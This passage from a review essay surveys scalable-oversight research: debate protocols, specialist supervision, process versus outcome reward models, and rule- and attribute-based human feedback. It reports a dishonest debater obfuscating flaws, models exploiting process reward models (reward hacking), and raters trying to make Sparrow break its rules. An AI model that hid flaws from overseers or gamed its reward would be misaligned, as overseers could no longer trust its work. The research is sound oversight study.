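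An engineer reviewing the dam analysis could be in the same position. She might know from past floods that the spillway is too small but be unable to say which of two hundred steps is wrong. If the rules require her to name the step, she will lose the argument.

She also can't ask judges to distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. In the physics debates, two honest arguments had each reached about 30 claims with less than half of its argument tree written out. A judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, a level of certainty that Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

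They conclude that people can trust a large argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors in their physics arguments, so it is uncertain how common the problem is.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. The prover then picks one subclaim and states whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and that subclaim is split next. In the last round, a human judge settles one small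 question. The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it was right about the direction, and loses points if it was wrong.

Suppose the prover offers five subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator can give each a 20 percent chance of being false and add that exactly one is false. Judging each subclaim separately would leave out that second fact. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate that it is 80 percent likely to be true is off by only 20 points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to at most 4 points, so the prover gains very little by obfuscating.

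Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, averaged over many questions, an estimator can defeat a dishonest prover without needing vastly more computing power. Their bound on the extra computation grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim, so a claim can be split into only a few subclaims at a time.

An honest prover can win only if we also assume that it knows the correct answer to every subclaim and that its argument is stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε.

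Suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works. To erase the majority, a quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong. If we choose that quarter at random, each favorable study has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is always overturned, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. Now suppose a proof has 1,000 necessary steps. If we make one random step false, each step has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, but the proof always fails, so ρ is 1,000.

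Without stability, an estimator could lie about the conclusion while being almost right about every subclaim, and the honest prover would have no large error to point to. Stability also affects how many debates training needs, because the number required for a useful signal grows as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is on the order of 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10.

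The prover loses even with a correct argument if that argument is not stable. The protocol is meant to be safe then, but it cannot confirm the right answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. Their 2026 revision corrects an error that the original definition of stability caused in the main theorem.

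In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. They leave open whether human judges can tell when evidence is independent. In the plane-crash experiment by Pilditch and colleagues, people often misjudged dependence even when they knew about it.

Barnes replied in the comments that she was impressed by the mathematics but the protocol does not solve her original examples. It excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that depends on every step. Irving agreed that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of the problem. He added that the two AI systems need similar abilities, since a much stronger prover could hide flaws from the estimator. He also called systematic bias in human judges a big issue. A person gives the last answer in every debate, and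 the protocol rewards both systems for matching it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not test the protocol on people. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues the theoretical work on stability. Barnes and Irving both want more experiments with human judges. Barnes would prefer well-trained judges who study each case closely, and would ask whether they are right almost every time. She would not be satisfied with a small average improvement across many quick judgments.

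### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, keep the problem whole instead of dividing it into a tree, and rely on what each specialist can rule out. For example, a cardiologist may not know what a patient has but may be sure that it is not heart disease.

The method requires multiple-choice questions in which each of the K options belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the organizers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the option in that specialist's field is correct. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, and a "no" rules out one option.

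The "no" answers are enough to estimate how often an AI system is right. A correct answer from the system never matches the option that the specialist ruled out. Because the organizers choose specialists at random, the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones, so a wrong answer matches it one time in K − 1. Each match therefore stands for K − 1 wrong answers. If q is the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out option, its estimated accuracy is

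A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose specialists rule out one of four options on each of 300 questions, and the system's answer avoids the ruled-out option on 279 of them. Then q is 0.93, and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.93 − 2 = 0.79. The system's answer matches the ruled-out option on the other 21 questions, which corresponds to an estimated 63 errors across all 300.

This formula depends on choosing a specialist at random, which the organizers can control, unlike the conditional independence of evidence that PIP depends on. However, they need more labels. To match the precision of a set of correct answers, they need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many "no" answers. That is 3.5 times as many with four options and 80 percent accuracy, but 71 times as many with 16 options and 20 percent accuracy.

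Yin and colleagues tested the formula on small OpenAI models with standard sets of exam questions. The table compares the models' accuracy on the full sets with estimates from smaller samples, averaged over three runs. For the last column, they also used some correct answers and gave more weight to whichever of the two estimates was more precise.

| Questions | Accuracy on the full set | Estimate from "no" answers | Combined estimate |
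|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 78.0% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| Medical licensing (MedQA) | 92.7% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 59.5% | 63.7% | 65.1% |
| Mathematics | 44.2% | 41.1% | 44.9% |
| Mathematics, with written reasoning | 83.9% | 81.4% | 83.9% |

The estimates from "no" answers alone are all within about 4 points of the full result because Yin and colleagues used enough labels to match the precision of 300 correct answers, or 120 for GPQA. With only 300 "no" answers, the MMLU-Pro estimates had a standard deviation of 12.5 points between runs.

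No specialist took part in these tests. Yin and colleagues generated the "no" answers from the known correct ones, so their simulated specialists never made mistakes, as real ones would. If specialists wrongly ruled out their own field in 10 percent of the cases where it held the answer, a perfect system with four options would appear only about 90 percent accurate. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be biased or unsure and that their fields may overlap.

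They also used the "no" answers to guide two programs that automatically search for better ways to organize an AI system's work. On science, mathematics and medical questions, the resulting systems did better than several designed by hand. For each program, Yin and colleagues scored candidates both by q and by the corrected estimate and reported whichever worked better, which somewhat favors their method.

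In a tree, one specialist's mistake can ruin the verdict on a whole argument, while here it only slightly changes an average over hundreds of questions. But the average doesn't show whether the answer in a single case is right. A doctor who knows that an AI system diagnoses 79 percent of patients correctly still has to decide whether to trust its diagnosis of the next one. The cardiologist's "no" answers that question only if the system diagnosed heart disease.

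## Mathematical solutions graded step by step

A written solution to a mathematics problem is already divided into steps, so nobody has to decide how to split it. The grader can read the earlier steps before judging a later one, which people in the factored-cognition experiments often could not do. Because a computer can check many final answers, researchers can count how often a grading method leads to a correct solution.

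In process supervision, people mark the steps of many AI-written solutions as right or wrong, and a process reward model learns to predict their marks. The model then scores each step of a new solution, and a rule combines the step scores into one. In outcome supervision, an outcome reward model learns only from whether each solution reached the correct final answer, and it gives a new solution a single score. To compare the two, researchers usually have a language model write many solutions to a problem, then check the final answer of the solution each reward model scores highest.

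### Two early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the methods on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Raters saw each problem with a reference solution and marked the first step in the AI's solution that contained a major mistake. Every step before it counted as correct, and the rest counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

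The language model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem. The table shows how often the chosen answer was wrong, and how often a solution with a right answer contained a wrong step.

| How the language model learned | How it chose among its solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| From final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
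| From human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two reward models did about equally well. The last column is based on 200 solutions per row, and its 4.4 percent would be 0.6 percent if both raters had to find a mistake and 8.3 percent if one was enough. The first two rows differ more. Training on final answers alone produced nearly as many right answers as training on human solutions, but more of those answers came from bad reasoning. One solution included the statement "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the right number of masks.

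The outcome reward model apparently learned to check steps without being trained on step labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that models can recognize a correct step more easily than they can work out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where incorrect steps rarely lead to correct answers.

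Six months later, OpenAI researchers reached a different conclusion in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). They used a version of GPT-4 and the MATH collection of harder, competition-style problems. Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral (valid but misleading or unhelpful) and stopped at the first negative one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers mostly showed labelers solutions that had wrong answers but scored highly with the current process reward model. In a simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label as useful as about 2.6 ordinary ones.

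The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems when choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem, clearly more than the outcome reward model. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it was right 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome reward model and 61.3 percent for the most common answer.

The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner test with smaller models. They used the large process reward model in place of human labelers and trained three small reward models on the same solutions with different labels. One model's labels identified the first wrong step, another's showed only whether any step was wrong, and the third's showed only whether the final answer was right. The model trained on the first wrong step performed best by a wide margin,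 and the one trained on final answers performed worst.

Lightman and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement with the earlier study to the number of labels. In their small-scale test, step labels beat outcome labels whenever both covered the same number of solutions, but a small set of step labels worked only about as well as a large set of outcome labels. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions. Their process reward model also started as a copy of the outcome reward model, which would have made the two more alike.

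### No one judged a whole solution

Neither study compared local human judgments with holistic human judgments. The outcome labels came from a program that compared final answers, which takes little effort and is nearly always right about the answer. In the small-scale test, the label for a whole solution came from the large model's step scores, so it also combined local judgments. That test shows that a reward model learns more from labels that locate the mistake, but not whether a person who read the whole solution and gave one verdict would have judged it less accurately.

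Lightman and colleagues point out that without an answer to check, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake. A careful overall verdict would then take nearly as much work as step labels, since the grader would only have to add where the mistake is. This is a good argument for step labels on work like the dam analysis, which has no answer key.

But the labelers in both studies had an answer to check against. Uesato and colleagues' raters saw a reference solution, and Lightman and colleagues' labelers saw the correct final answer. On the training solutions, pairs of Uesato and colleagues' raters agreed on the first wrong step 92 percent of the time, after the least consistent raters had been dropped. On solutions with right answers, they agreed 87 percent of the time about whether there was any mistake. Because most of those solutions were sound, much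 of that agreement could be chance, and the chance-corrected figure (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement. People seem to be good at finding a mistake when they know from a wrong answer that there is one, but the engineer does not know whether the dam analysis reached the right conclusion.

### Labels without people

Paying people to label each step is expensive, so many developers generate the labels automatically. A model starts from a given step and finishes the solution several times, often eight. If any attempt reaches the correct answer, the step is labeled correct.

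These labels can mark wrong steps as correct and correct steps as wrong. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model notices and repairs the mistake in 20 percent of its attempts. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, so the wrong step counts as correct 83 percent of the time. Now suppose a step is correct, but the problem is hard and the model solves it from there in only 5 percent of attempts. All eight attempts fail 66 percent of the time, and the correct step counts as wrong. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) notes that the problem of wrong steps counting as correct gets worse as models learn to correct themselves. Labeling about a million steps this way also took roughly 23,000 hours of computing on a single high-end chip.

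Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained process reward models on three kinds of labels. They measured how often each model picked a correct answer from eight solutions, averaged over seven collections of problems. They also tested the models on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a model that approves everything scores zero.

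| Source of step labels | Training samples | Right answer picked | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic completion | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| An AI judge reading each step | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, even with less than a third of the data, but they gave no advantage in picking answers. None of the three models beat taking the most common answer, which was right 66.2 percent of the time. Lightman and colleagues found a lead over the most common answer, but it did not carry over to these smaller models, which had only eight solutions to choose from.

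Zhang and colleagues then kept only the roughly 40 percent of solutions for which automatic completion and the AI judge agreed on where the first error was. A model trained on a larger set filtered this way scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, and a bigger version of the model scored 78.3. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that they simply asked to check the steps, scored 87.9. Good step labels still matter for smaller, specialized models. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that, among its process reward models, one with large-scale step supervision did best on ProcessBench and one trained on guessed step labels did very poorly.

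### Turning step scores into one score

Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores. Their labels stop at the first mistake, so the model learns how likely a step is to be correct when all the earlier ones are. By the chain rule, the product of those probabilities is the probability that every step is correct, whether or not errors in different steps are independent. Multiplying would assume independence if each score were instead the probability that a step is correct on its own.

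Multiplying step scores still penalizes long solutions. Twenty steps at 0.97 have a product of 0.54 and a minimum of 0.97. The product is right if each step really has a 3 percent chance of being wrong. But if the model never scores a step above 0.97, even when the step is 99.5 percent safe, the correct product is 0.90, and the model's underconfidence has compounded just as the newspaper editors' bias did. The minimum avoids this problem but ignores how small real risks add up. A four-step solution with scores of 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.6 has a product of 0.55, about the same as the twenty-step solution, but its minimum is only 0.6.

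The choice of rule hardly affected which solutions were selected. Lightman and colleagues tried both rules, counting neutral steps as either correct or incorrect. The four combinations solved between 77.4 and 78.2 percent of the problems, a difference of four problems out of 500. All the candidates answer the same problem and tend to have similar lengths, so a rule that lowers every score may leave their order almost unchanged. But the choice would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to accept a single solution, which could score 0.54 under one rule and 0.97 under the other.

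The right rule for combining step scores also depends on what the labels mean. Uesato and colleagues' labels record whether all the steps so far are correct, so the score at the last step already covers the whole solution. If a doubtful third step lowers the score to 0.6 and the next seven steps are sound and leave it unchanged, the solution's score should be 0.6. Multiplying the step scores would count the same doubt eight times and give less than 0.02.

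Automatic labels raise a similar problem, because they estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using only the last step's score when the labels are automatic, and the product or minimum of all the steps' scores when the labels come from people or an AI judge. Their results for eight solutions written by a small model fit this advice fairly well.

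| Source of step labels | Last score | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic completion (Math-Shepherd dataset) | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| People (PRM800K) | 64.7% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Automatic completion and AI judge in agreement | 66.1% | 67.6% | 67.1% |

But when a larger model wrote the solutions, the three rules differed by at most 0.2 points for the automatic labels in the first row. The advice is sound in theory, but its measured benefit is small and inconsistent.

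### When a wrong step leads to a right answer

Suppose the third step of a solution gives 7 × 8 as 54, and the fourth doubles this to get 108. The doubling is correct, but the result is false. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) argues that it makes little sense to ask whether such a step is correct by itself, and instead labels the solution up to each step. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test built on recent olympiad problems, counts any step derived from an earlier mistake as wrong. Under either convention, steps after the first error add no evidence about whether the solution is sound.

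Now suppose the sixth step corrects 7 × 8 to 56 and redoes the calculation. A process reward model that has learned to treat every step after a mistake as wrong will still reject the solution. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined the 15.3 percent of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. Process reward models were particularly bad at recognizing that these answers were right, and larger ones did worse than smaller ones. Outcome reward models improved with size.

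Zhang and colleagues tested process reward models on the same kind of solutions but counted a model as successful if it found the wrong step. Their own 7-billion-parameter model did so 53.9 percent of the time, compared with 38.2 percent for one trained on human labels and 3.8 percent for one trained on the Math-Shepherd labels. Zhang and colleagues can therefore count as a success what Lee and colleagues count as a failure to notice a recovery. Neither score separates solutions that correct their mistakes from those that are right by luck, though an engineer would accept a dam analysis that corrects its own units error but not one in which two errors happen to cancel.

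*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses part of this problem by having an AI judge read what follows each step. If later reasoning repairs a flaw in the step, the judge labels the step incorrect even when the final answer is right. This improves the step labels, but someone still has to decide whether the repaired solution should pass.

Finding the first error is harder than judging a typical step. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3.1, classified 94.1 percent of steps correctly but found the first error only 82.5 percent of the time. The paper takes the gap as a sign that locating errors is a different skill, but it may only reflect accumulated mistakes, because a judge has to be right about every step up to and including the first error. If a judge had a 94.1 percent chance of being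 right about each step, independently of the others, it would correctly locate a first error in the third step 83 percent of the time. The test also used 100 artificial logic exercises rather than mathematical solutions.

### Using step scores as rewards

So far the reward models have mostly chosen among finished solutions, but developers can also use them to train a language model to write steps that score well. Uesato and colleagues saw a safety advantage in this, because a model rewarded for each action on its merits has no incentive to manipulate people to get a better outcome later. They added that the written steps might not match the model's internal reasoning.

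The Chinese company DeepSeek tried step-level rewards for its reasoning model R1 and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. Outside well-structured problems, it is hard to define a step. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Finally, a language model trained against a process reward model learns to exploit the reward model's errors, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek instead rewarded R1 based on its answers, which were checked with fixed rules or against known solutions. The finished model solved 97.3 percent of MATH-500, the 500 problems on which Lightman and colleagues had tested their reward models, and did not need the 1,860 attempts per problem used in those tests.

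DeepSeek does not rule out step-level rewards, and later studies are divided. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns that models can exploit a process reward model without reasoning any better. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a very small model rewarded only for its steps often contradicted itself over a long solution, although each step looked plausible. The same model made more arithmetic and derivation errors when rewarded only for its answers. Combining the two rewards led to fewer catastrophic errors.

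*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) had more success. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, its step-level rewards raised the share of correct steps from 60.8 to 85.2 percent. Every solution with a right answer also had entirely correct reasoning, but there were at most 14 such solutions, because the year's two exams have 30 problems in total and the model answered 46.7 percent of them correctly.

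### Writing a critique before the verdict

Newer reward models often write a critique before they give a score. Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of reward model, which judged either whole solutions or single steps, with or without writing a critique first. In mathematics, judging steps worked better than judging whole solutions among the models that wrote no critique. Among those that wrote one, judging whole solutions was slightly better, and both kinds outperformed the models that wrote none.

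Across 14 subjects, including law and health, whole-solution critiques did best overall and step-by-step critiques fell behind. A model that critiques the whole solution resembles a person who gives an itemized verdict, since it can consider the parts before judging the whole. The step-by-step version must reject a solution as soon as it finds one wrong step. If it wrongly rejects 2 percent of sound steps, it will reject 18 percent of sound ten-step solutions and 64 percent of sound fifty-step ones. The step-by-step version's advantage over choosing the most common answer did tend to shrink in subjects with longer solutions, while the whole-solution version's advantage grew.

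The comparison also favored whole-solution critiques because their labels were more reliable. The questions were multiple-choice, so whole-solution labels came from an answer key, while step labels came from another AI model and contained mistakes. Lee and colleagues also discarded any training critique that disagreed with the labels. This left about 172,000 whole-solution critiques but only 94,000 step-by-step ones, and it removed many of the long solutions on which the step-by-step model later did badly. An overseer without an answer key would have to get whole-solution labels from people or another model, and those could be just as unreliable as step labels.

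Proofs have no final answer to compare with a key, so DeepSeek returned to judging the reasoning when it trained a model to write proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier that reads a proof and identifies its problems. The verifier sometimes reported problems that didn't exist, so DeepSeek added a second step to check whether they were real. Human reviewers who have to list faults may also need their criticisms checked.

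## Human feedback by passage, attribute and rule in reward models

Most requests to an AI system have no answer key, so developers depend on human judgment to reward a clear explanation or a harmless conversation. People usually choose between two whole answers. From 2022 on, several teams also asked people about single passages, qualities or rules. Reward models learned to predict these judgments, and a formula combined the predictions into one reward.

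### Marking the errors in an answer

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tried this on factual questions that take about a paragraph to answer. Workers read a question, some Wikipedia passages and an answer from a small language model. They highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and text that the passages contradicted or did not support. They also noted what information the answer lacked.

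Three reward models learned from these marks. The first gives each clause +1 if it predicts no relevance error and −1 if it predicts one. The second does the same for factual errors in each sentence, and the third scores the completeness of the whole answer. The total reward is

R = w₁ × (sum over clauses) + w₂ × (sum over sentences) + w₃ × (completeness)

minus a penalty that keeps the language model from drifting too far from its original way of writing. The standard weights were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3.

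Suppose someone asks when a dam's spillway was built. Answer A is one true sentence with two relevant clauses, but it leaves out a later reconstruction. Answer B gives both dates in three true sentences, but four of its six clauses are about the town's history.

| | Clauses | Sentences | Completeness | Reward if w₁ = 0.3 | Reward if w₁ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | +2 | +1 | −0.5 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
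| Answer B | −2 | +3 | +0.5 | 1.05 | 0.85 |

Raising the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4 puts A ahead of B. B also has a questionable advantage in the sum because it has more sentences. It earns three points for facts and A only one, although B is no more accurate. If the formula averaged over sentences, both would get the same credit for facts.

Wu and colleagues trained language models with w₁ set to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Between the lowest and highest settings, the average answer became about a third shorter, and the share of sentences that the reward model classified as factually sound fell from 86 to 76 percent. The researchers had picked 0.3 after a search because all three rewards rose during training at that setting. That is a sensible engineering criterion, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a reader would give up to avoid a digression.

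For comparison, the same workers chose between whole answers, and the researchers trained another language model on those choices. On 200 test questions, evaluators rated the model trained on error marks better overall on 61, worse on 49 and equal on the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Its lead on completeness was clearer, at 39 to 19. It also made fewer factual and relevance errors, while the model trained on whole-answer choices made more relevance errors than before that training. But the evaluators used the same error definitions that had shaped the split reward, which gave the model trained on error marks an advantage on every measure except the overall one.

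Workers took about six minutes per question either to mark and correct the errors in one answer or to compare six pairs drawn from four answers. Two workers agreed on 83 percent of clauses, 92 percent of sentences and 85 percent of judgments about completeness, and they agreed less about overall preferences. Chance could account for much of the agreement on completeness, because workers called 75 percent of answers incomplete, and two people guessing at that rate would agree 62.5 percent of the time.

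The clearest evidence comes from a second task, reducing toxic language, in which a program scored the toxicity of the text. One language model received a single reward for the whole text. Another received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity before the sentence minus the toxicity after it. The intermediate scores cancel when these rewards are added up, so both models' total rewards depended only on the toxicity of the finished text. The average toxicity of the worst of four outputs fell from 0.192 to 0.081 with sentence rewards and to 0.130 with the single reward. Since the scoring program and the total reward were the same, the gain came from showing the model where the toxicity arose, much as labels that locate the first wrong step help in mathematics.

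### Rules beside an overall preference

A year earlier, DeepMind had split human feedback by rule to train Sparrow, a chatbot that answers questions and can search the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice." In one task, raters picked the best of several replies. In another, they received a single rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then judged whether it had.

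One type of reward model learned the preferences, and another learned to estimate the chance that a reply followed a given rule. During training, the total reward was

R = preference + average rule score − penalties for length and bad formatting

with the preference and rule scores rescaled to make them comparable. To choose among eight finished replies, Sparrow used a different formula. It converted the preference score to a number between 0 and 1 and multiplied it by the geometric mean of the rule probabilities, which for 23 rules is the 23rd root of their product.

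The two formulas treat a broken rule differently. Suppose a reply has a 1 percent chance of following one rule and is certain to follow the other 22. Before any rescaling, the ordinary average is 0.96 and the geometric mean is 0.82. If the first probability falls to zero, the average hardly changes, but the geometric mean drops to zero and the reply ranks below any reply with a positive score. With the average, a reply that pleases raters enough can make up for breaking a rule.

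People who tried to make the finished Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8 percent of conversations. Training on preferences alone made raters like the replies more but also increased violations. Glaese and colleagues suspect that many raters who chose between replies had never done the rule task and may have unknowingly picked replies that broke rules.

The researchers also compared specific rules with a general one on the same conversations. Raters judged whether a conversation broke each specific rule about harm, and whether it broke a general rule against harmful statements. Under the specific rules, the researchers counted a conversation as harmful if it broke any of them. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.53 with the specific rules and 0.37 with the general one. It was 0.44 in a separate task, choosing the best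 of three replies. Specific questions made raters more consistent, although agreement remained low for subtle rules such as the one against microaggressions. However, two raters can agree that a reply gives financial advice without knowing whether the reply would harm anyone.

A classifier that judged each rule separately also beat one that gave a single verdict on safety. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that did not, the rule-by-rule classifier ranked them correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the single-verdict classifier. With half the training data, the figures were 81 and 69 percent. But the correct answers in this test came from the specific rules, and the two classifiers also differed in design, so splitting the judgment may not explain the whole gap.

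In at least 19 of 566 conversations where raters tried to provoke any kind of harm, they found a harm that no specific rule covered. But raters looking for harm in general seldom tried to elicit financial advice, even though their instructions listed the rule about it. An overseer could use specific rules to direct the search and a general question to catch harms the rules omit.

Some harms appear only across many conversations, so adding a rule for raters to apply to single conversations would not solve them. Sparrow could obey the rule against stereotypes in every reply and still rarely mention women when asked about notable scientists. On one test of gender stereotypes, where 0 means no bias, its bias score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 after training.

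### Who sets the weights

The designers chose how the parts of the reward counted in both of these systems. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, let people's overall preferences decide instead. A language model, not a person, scored each answer on 13 features, including factuality, readability, repetitiveness and whether the answer was too long. A logistic regression then found the weights that best predicted which of two answers people had preferred:

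P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ + … + λ₁₃d₁₃))

Here each d is A's score on a feature minus B's, and each λ is that feature's weight. This is the usual formula for preferences, with a weighted sum in place of the single score r.

In one data set, with GPT-3.5 scoring the features, the largest weights were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for sufficient detail and 0.187 for factuality. In one pair of answers about the *Mona Lisa*, the first correctly attributed the painting to Leonardo da Vinci and the second to a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" in the late 18th century. The correct answer scored 1.05 points higher on helpfulness and 1.41 higher on factuality, and the two tied on detail. On these three features alone, the predicted chance that a person prefers the correct answer is only 63 percent. A designer might well want a larger penalty for inventing a painter, but the regression weights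 reflect the choices people actually made.

The overall verdict therefore remains the standard when preferences set the weights. As in hiring, a formula fitted to past verdicts can remove inconsistency, but not a bias that most raters share. If people tend to prefer longer answers whatever their quality, the regression will give length a positive weight. Go and colleagues added length as a feature for one of their two data sets because it helped there.

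A visible weight is easier to correct than a bias hidden in a large reward model. A designer could set the weight on length to zero, for example, though some of the bias could return through the weight on sufficient detail, since longer answers usually contain more detail. If the designer sets every weight by hand, the formula depends on the designer's opinion instead of copying the raters' biases. Testing either set of weights would require an outcome that does not depend on anyone's overall impression, such as whether readers can use the answer to complete a task.

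One of the 13 features, helpfulness, is close to an overall verdict, so the formula is a kind of mechanical synthesis. Helpfulness had the largest weight when GPT-3.5 did the scoring, which makes the formula closer to holistic judgment than its 13 features suggest.

### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

Human preferences now have a narrower role in training. Lambert describes preference training as one of three stages, focused largely on style and subtle preferences, while another stage rewards answers that a program can check. Style is hard to divide into correct and incorrect clauses, but people can still rate separate qualities.

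Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both attribute ratings and overall preferences for the same answers. Annotators rated two answers on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained versions of one large reward model on different parts of these data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one answer is known to be better.

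| Human judgments used for training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ignoring their strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with strong ones counted up to three times | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then preferences counted by strength | 93.7 |

Chance alone could shift each score by about half a point, so the first four rows are nearly equal. Adding four attributes did not improve on helpfulness alone. Helpfulness is again close to an overall verdict, and the difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference. Ratings and preferences still complement each other, because annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. A further adjustment to the combined model raised its score to 94.1,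 the best on the public leaderboard in October 2024.

The annotators gave each preference just after rating both answers on five attributes, which may have made their choices more careful. The experiment shows that a reward model gains little from seeing the separate ratings, but it does not show whether people would have chosen as well without rating the attributes first.

Three to five people judged most pairs, and the agreement between their raw preferences was 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely. This filtering makes the training data more consistent, but selecting similar judgments raises agreement whether or not the discarded ones were wrong.

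### Pooling the ratings of several people

Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked when it is worth combining several people's answers to the same question with a more elaborate method than discarding outliers and averaging the rest. By "granular" they mean a finer rating scale, not a judgment split into parts. Their method combines answers from different people, whereas the methods above combine judgments about different attributes, passages or rules.

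Thirty-nine people in Thailand answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. The researchers used the answers of up to 20 of them to predict how the other 19 answered. One method averaged those answers and pulled the result toward the typical distribution. The other was a neural network that could learn each person's habits.

On the 11-point scale, the network needed 54 percent fewer people to match the average's accuracy. With answers grouped into five points, it needed 44 percent fewer, or about ten people instead of 18. With answers reduced to positive or negative, it still needed about 17.

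The reason is that averaging discards useful information. To predict how many people would give a score of −2 or lower, averaging counts how many raters did so and ignores whether the others answered −1 or +5. The network can use that difference, and it can learn that a −1 means more from a generous rater than from a harsh one. Yes-or-no answers contain little extra information to use. Sparrow's designers reduced graded judgments of rule violations to yes or no and dropped the unsure ones, so a more sophisticated way of combining those labels would probably have gained little.

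When Kagrecha and colleagues used a measure closer to how reward models learn, the saving on a five-point scale fell to 29 percent. Training the network also takes ratings. In their example, 10,000 questions with 20 raters each require 200,000 ratings. With the network, they would need 14 raters per question, plus 20 more people on 1,000 training questions, for a total of 160,000 ratings. They did not train a reward model on the pooled answers. The method suits a stable group of raters better than a crowd in which each person answers only a few questions.

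### Training hard against a split reward

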